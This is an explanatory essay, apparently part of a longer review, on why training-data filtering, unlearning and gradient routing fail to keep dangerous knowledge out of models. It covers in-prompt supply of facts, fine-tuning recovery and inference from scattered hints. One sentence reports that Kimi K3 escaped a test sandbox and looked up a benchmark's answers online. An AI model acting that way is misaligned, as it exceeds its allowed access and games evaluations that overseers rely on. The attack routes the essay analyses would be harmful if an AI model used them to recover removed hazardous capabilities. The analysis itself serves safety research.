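O'Brien and colleagues tested their 6.9-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. An expert was supposed to be able to answer the questions unaided, while a non-expert was supposed to find them hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models answered once with the question alone and once open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

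The filtered models did well when given the abstract, as did the unfiltered one. Deleting the documents had kept facts out of the models, but they could still understand text that contained those facts. Circuit-breaking, the post-hoc method that scrambles hidden states, made models much worse at using the abstract. But no defence, including filtering combined with circuit-breaking, worked when the attacker fine-tuned the model before supplying the abstract.

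Finding an answer in one short passage is easy, so the exam doesn't show that a filtered model could turn fifty papers into a working procedure. O'Brien and colleagues also argue that a search tool adds little danger when a person could run the same search. That is probably right for looking up single facts, but less so if the model can combine sources, explain them and troubleshoot.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a context limit of 1 million tokens, enough for about 160 papers of the average length in O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attack. In the DETER experiments, fine-tuning on the equivalent of 16 papers returned a filtered model's loss on medical papers to normal. An attacker who could collect enough text for that fine-tuning could therefore fit all of it in one prompt, although putting papers in a prompt is not the same as training on them.

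The model may also find the text on its own. Constantin (2026) mentions in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, Kimi K3, escaped a test sandbox and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Similarly, Maiwald and colleagues warn that filtering may work less well on protein models that look up related sequences while making a prediction, because these models could retrieve the viral sequences left out of their training data.

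### Why deletion and routing share this limit

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argued that no way of removing knowledge can prevent its use in a prompt. In their example, a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. The developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. But the model still needs "big" and "striped" to understand zebras, so a user can define a tiger in the prompt and the model can reason about tigers again. In symbols,

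M̂(prompt + x) ≈ M(x)

where M is the original model, M̂ is the model after removal, and x is a question about the removed subject.

This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it applies even to a model that never trained on the unwanted text. Removal methods try to match that model, so matching it more closely can't solve the problem.

The earlier two-parameter model makes the same point if we add a term c for what the model gets from the prompt:

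prediction = r + f + c

Deletion and perfect routing both leave the finished model without r or f, so a prompt that supplies c = 1 produces the full answer. A gradient mask can't prevent this because it acts only during training. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable as filtering to information supplied in a prompt, though they did not test this.

A method that damages how the model processes a subject might do better, as circuit-breaking did before fine-tuning. Gradient ascent makes a model bad at predicting medical text, and token removal leaves it unfamiliar with medical words, so either might make it harder for the model to use a medical passage. But the user could explain the unfamiliar words in the prompt, much as in the tiger example. Testing these models on an open-book exam would show how much protection remains.

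Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to screen prompts and answers. They concede that screening has limits, partly because a user can split a forbidden request into parts that each look harmless. They also consider teaching the model that some knowledge is off limits, but the developer would have to foresee the harmful uses, and a refusal might reveal which recipes are dangerous. Screening, like other defences that run on a developer's servers, doesn't help once the weights are public.

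A model's ability to use supplied text can be an advantage if the model stays on the developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users access to a database of dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmful and beneficial uses), so the developer could serve everyone with one filtered model. Routing offers similar control by switching modules on and off, and its complete model may understand the subject better than a filtered model that relies on the database. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that adding a subject by fine-tuning may work less well than including it in pretraining, and the same could be true of adding it through the prompt.

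### Working out a fact from scattered hints

A filter can also fail before anyone writes a prompt, because the remaining documents may together imply a dangerous fact even if a developer deletes every statement of it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) tested whether models can combine such hints during training.

In one task, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five places with names such as "City 50337". One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. That distance puts the city on a large circle around Sydney, and distances to other cities narrow it down until only Paris fits. None of the training examples identified the city, and every known city was at least 2,000 km away.

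After training on 5,045 examples per hidden city, the models named the city correctly 56% of the time on average. They assigned a probability of 57% to the correct local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The models had probably combined the distance hints during training, because the questions included none of them and the models wrote out no reasoning.

The other tasks had mixed results:

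| Task | What the model had to infer | GPT-3.5 result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time | The models' probabilities gave the right bias in 22 of 24 cases |
| Functions | A rule such as "add 14", from inputs and outputs | Correct for most simple rules, poor on more complex ones |
| Hidden bits | Whether each variable is 0 or 1, from sums of several variables | 80% average probability on the right value |
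| Mixed functions | Which two unnamed rules produced the data | Better than the baseline, but still poor |

The coin task shows how evidence can be spread over many documents, since telling the two biases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. Fine-tuning also worked better than putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt, though the researchers had not tried to optimise the prompts and did not let the model reason step by step.

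GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. On three of those tasks, it was no better at predicting the training examples, so its advantage there was not just a closer fit to the data. They cautioned that the two models may differ in more than size. They also thought models of the time were unlikely to make the more complex inferences a dangerous subject would require. But GPT-4 came out in 2023, so that judgement is weak evidence about current models.

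Later studies found other inferences of this kind. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to always take the risky option and could then report that they were risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a model that was trained on nineteenth-century bird names and began to act more generally as if it were from the nineteenth century. These results concern a model's behaviour rather than scientific facts. A more direct test would delete a hazardous fact from the pretraining data, keep the hints, and check whether the model could infer the fact.

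Deletion offers no protection against hints that the filter leaves in the data. Routing might offer a little protection if the removable part of the network absorbed some of what the model learned from unlabelled hints. But a hint that looks like an ordinary laboratory protocol would probably train the rest of the network, as other laboratory protocols do.

Maiwald and colleagues' protein experiments are more encouraging. When they removed only some families of virus, the damage was largely confined to those families, and the models did not readily infer what was missing from what they had learned about the others. So some knowledge seems hard to infer even from closely related data. But these models had at most 3 billion parameters and can't reason in words, so a large language model might do better with comparable hints.

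### How better reasoning weakens a filter

A model that can reason step by step can derive the missing fact when someone asks for it, even if it didn't combine the hints during training. It can do this using general knowledge that the developer wanted to keep.

Suppose a derivation has k steps, the model gets each one right with probability q, and errors are independent. Its chance of reaching the right answer is

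P = qᵏ

If a model has never read the fact and must derive it in ten steps, it succeeds about 11% of the time when it gets 80% of steps right, and about 82% of the time when it gets 98% right. Its chances improve further if it can check its steps and try again.

The developer could delete the premises as well as the conclusion, but the premises are often useful, as "big" and "striped" are for understanding zebras. Shumailov and colleagues make the same point about a model that should help with school chemistry but not with making bombs. Routing the premises into removable parameters has the same drawback, because deleting those parameters also removes the useful chemistry. As models get better at reasoning, developers who use either approach must therefore remove more useful knowledge or accept that the model can derive more of the forbidden subject.

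Some facts can't be worked out by reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, or the result of an experiment that existing theory doesn't predict. Filtering should therefore be most effective for knowledge that depends on measurement or practical experience, and least effective for knowledge that follows from general principles. Much of hacking is probably in the second group, because it involves applying programming skills that developers want their models to have.

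### What Moonshot's cuts changed

Moonshot's removal of cyberattack-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training is a rare case in which a developer has reported results for a very large model with and without the cuts. Constantin gives these scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
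| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new model still gained 47.7 percentage points over K3, compared with the 57.2 it would have gained without them, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. Most of the rest may have come from better general programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

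According to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, Moonshot started from K3 instead of repeating the pretraining, and put much more compute into later training, especially reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. The released model therefore began with whatever K3 already knew about hacking, so this was not a test of filtering pretraining data.

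Part of the 9.5-point gap between the two versions could be latent ability that a little fine-tuning would bring out. Moonshot's scores can't settle this, because they describe the models before any attack. Attackers can now try such fine-tuning, since the weights can be downloaded from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page.

Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, which is a more modest aim than keeping hacking ability out. By its own figures, it succeeded, because the released model scored below DeepSeek's and the version without the cuts would have scored above it. This also suggests that the cuts offer the public little protection for now, because an attacker could use DeepSeek's model instead.

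### What Evo 2 lacks

Evo 2 is an open-weight model of DNA. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. Maiwald and colleagues report that Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes in 2025 and improved some of its dual-use capabilities. But without a version of Evo 2 trained on all the data, nobody can tell how much of the loss this reversed. The share recovered is

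recovery = (score after fine-tuning − filtered score) / (unfiltered score − filtered score)

and for Evo 2 the unfiltered score is unknown. The improvement could be a full recovery or a small part of one. It could also include gains that an unfiltered model would have made from the same fine-tuning.

Maiwald and colleagues measured such gains by fine-tuning a filtered 3-billion-parameter protein model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. The correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model.

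But most of the apparent recovery came from getting better at the task in general, since the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model. The 63% figure implies that the gap between the two models was about 0.116 before fine-tuning. Afterwards it was still 0.091, only about a fifth smaller.

It is also unclear how the compute needed to undo a filter changes with model size. In the protein models, matching the unfiltered model's predictions of viral sequences took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs at 150 million parameters and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. (One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations.) A model 20 times as large therefore needed at least 30 times as much compute. All the models had trained on the same number of tokens, so undoing the filter also took a larger share of pretraining compute in the larger model. Rathi and Radford and Glarou and Jaggi found the opposite trend in language models, so extrapolating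 to a much larger released model is risky in either direction.

### Why released language models say little about either method

Developers of released language models commonly filter their training data. Shilov and colleagues cite OpenAI's gpt-oss as an example, and Maiwald and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed frontier developers' disclosures in 2025 and found no precise account of what any developer had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.

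If OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss on hazardous text and the model still did badly on a test, that would be useful evidence about the danger of releasing it, but would not show that the filter was responsible. A model can also do badly because it is too small or the fine-tuning is poor. Ruling out these explanations would require a second model with the same design, trained on the unfiltered data. For a large model, that means paying for pretraining twice, which is probably why such pairs are rare. Moonshot's comparison avoided this cost because both versions started from K3.

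Even this limited evidence is missing for gradient routing, because no released frontier model is publicly known to use it. The largest GRAM model had less than 1/500 as many parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer could in principle use routing without disclosing it, since the published weights need not include the removable parameters.
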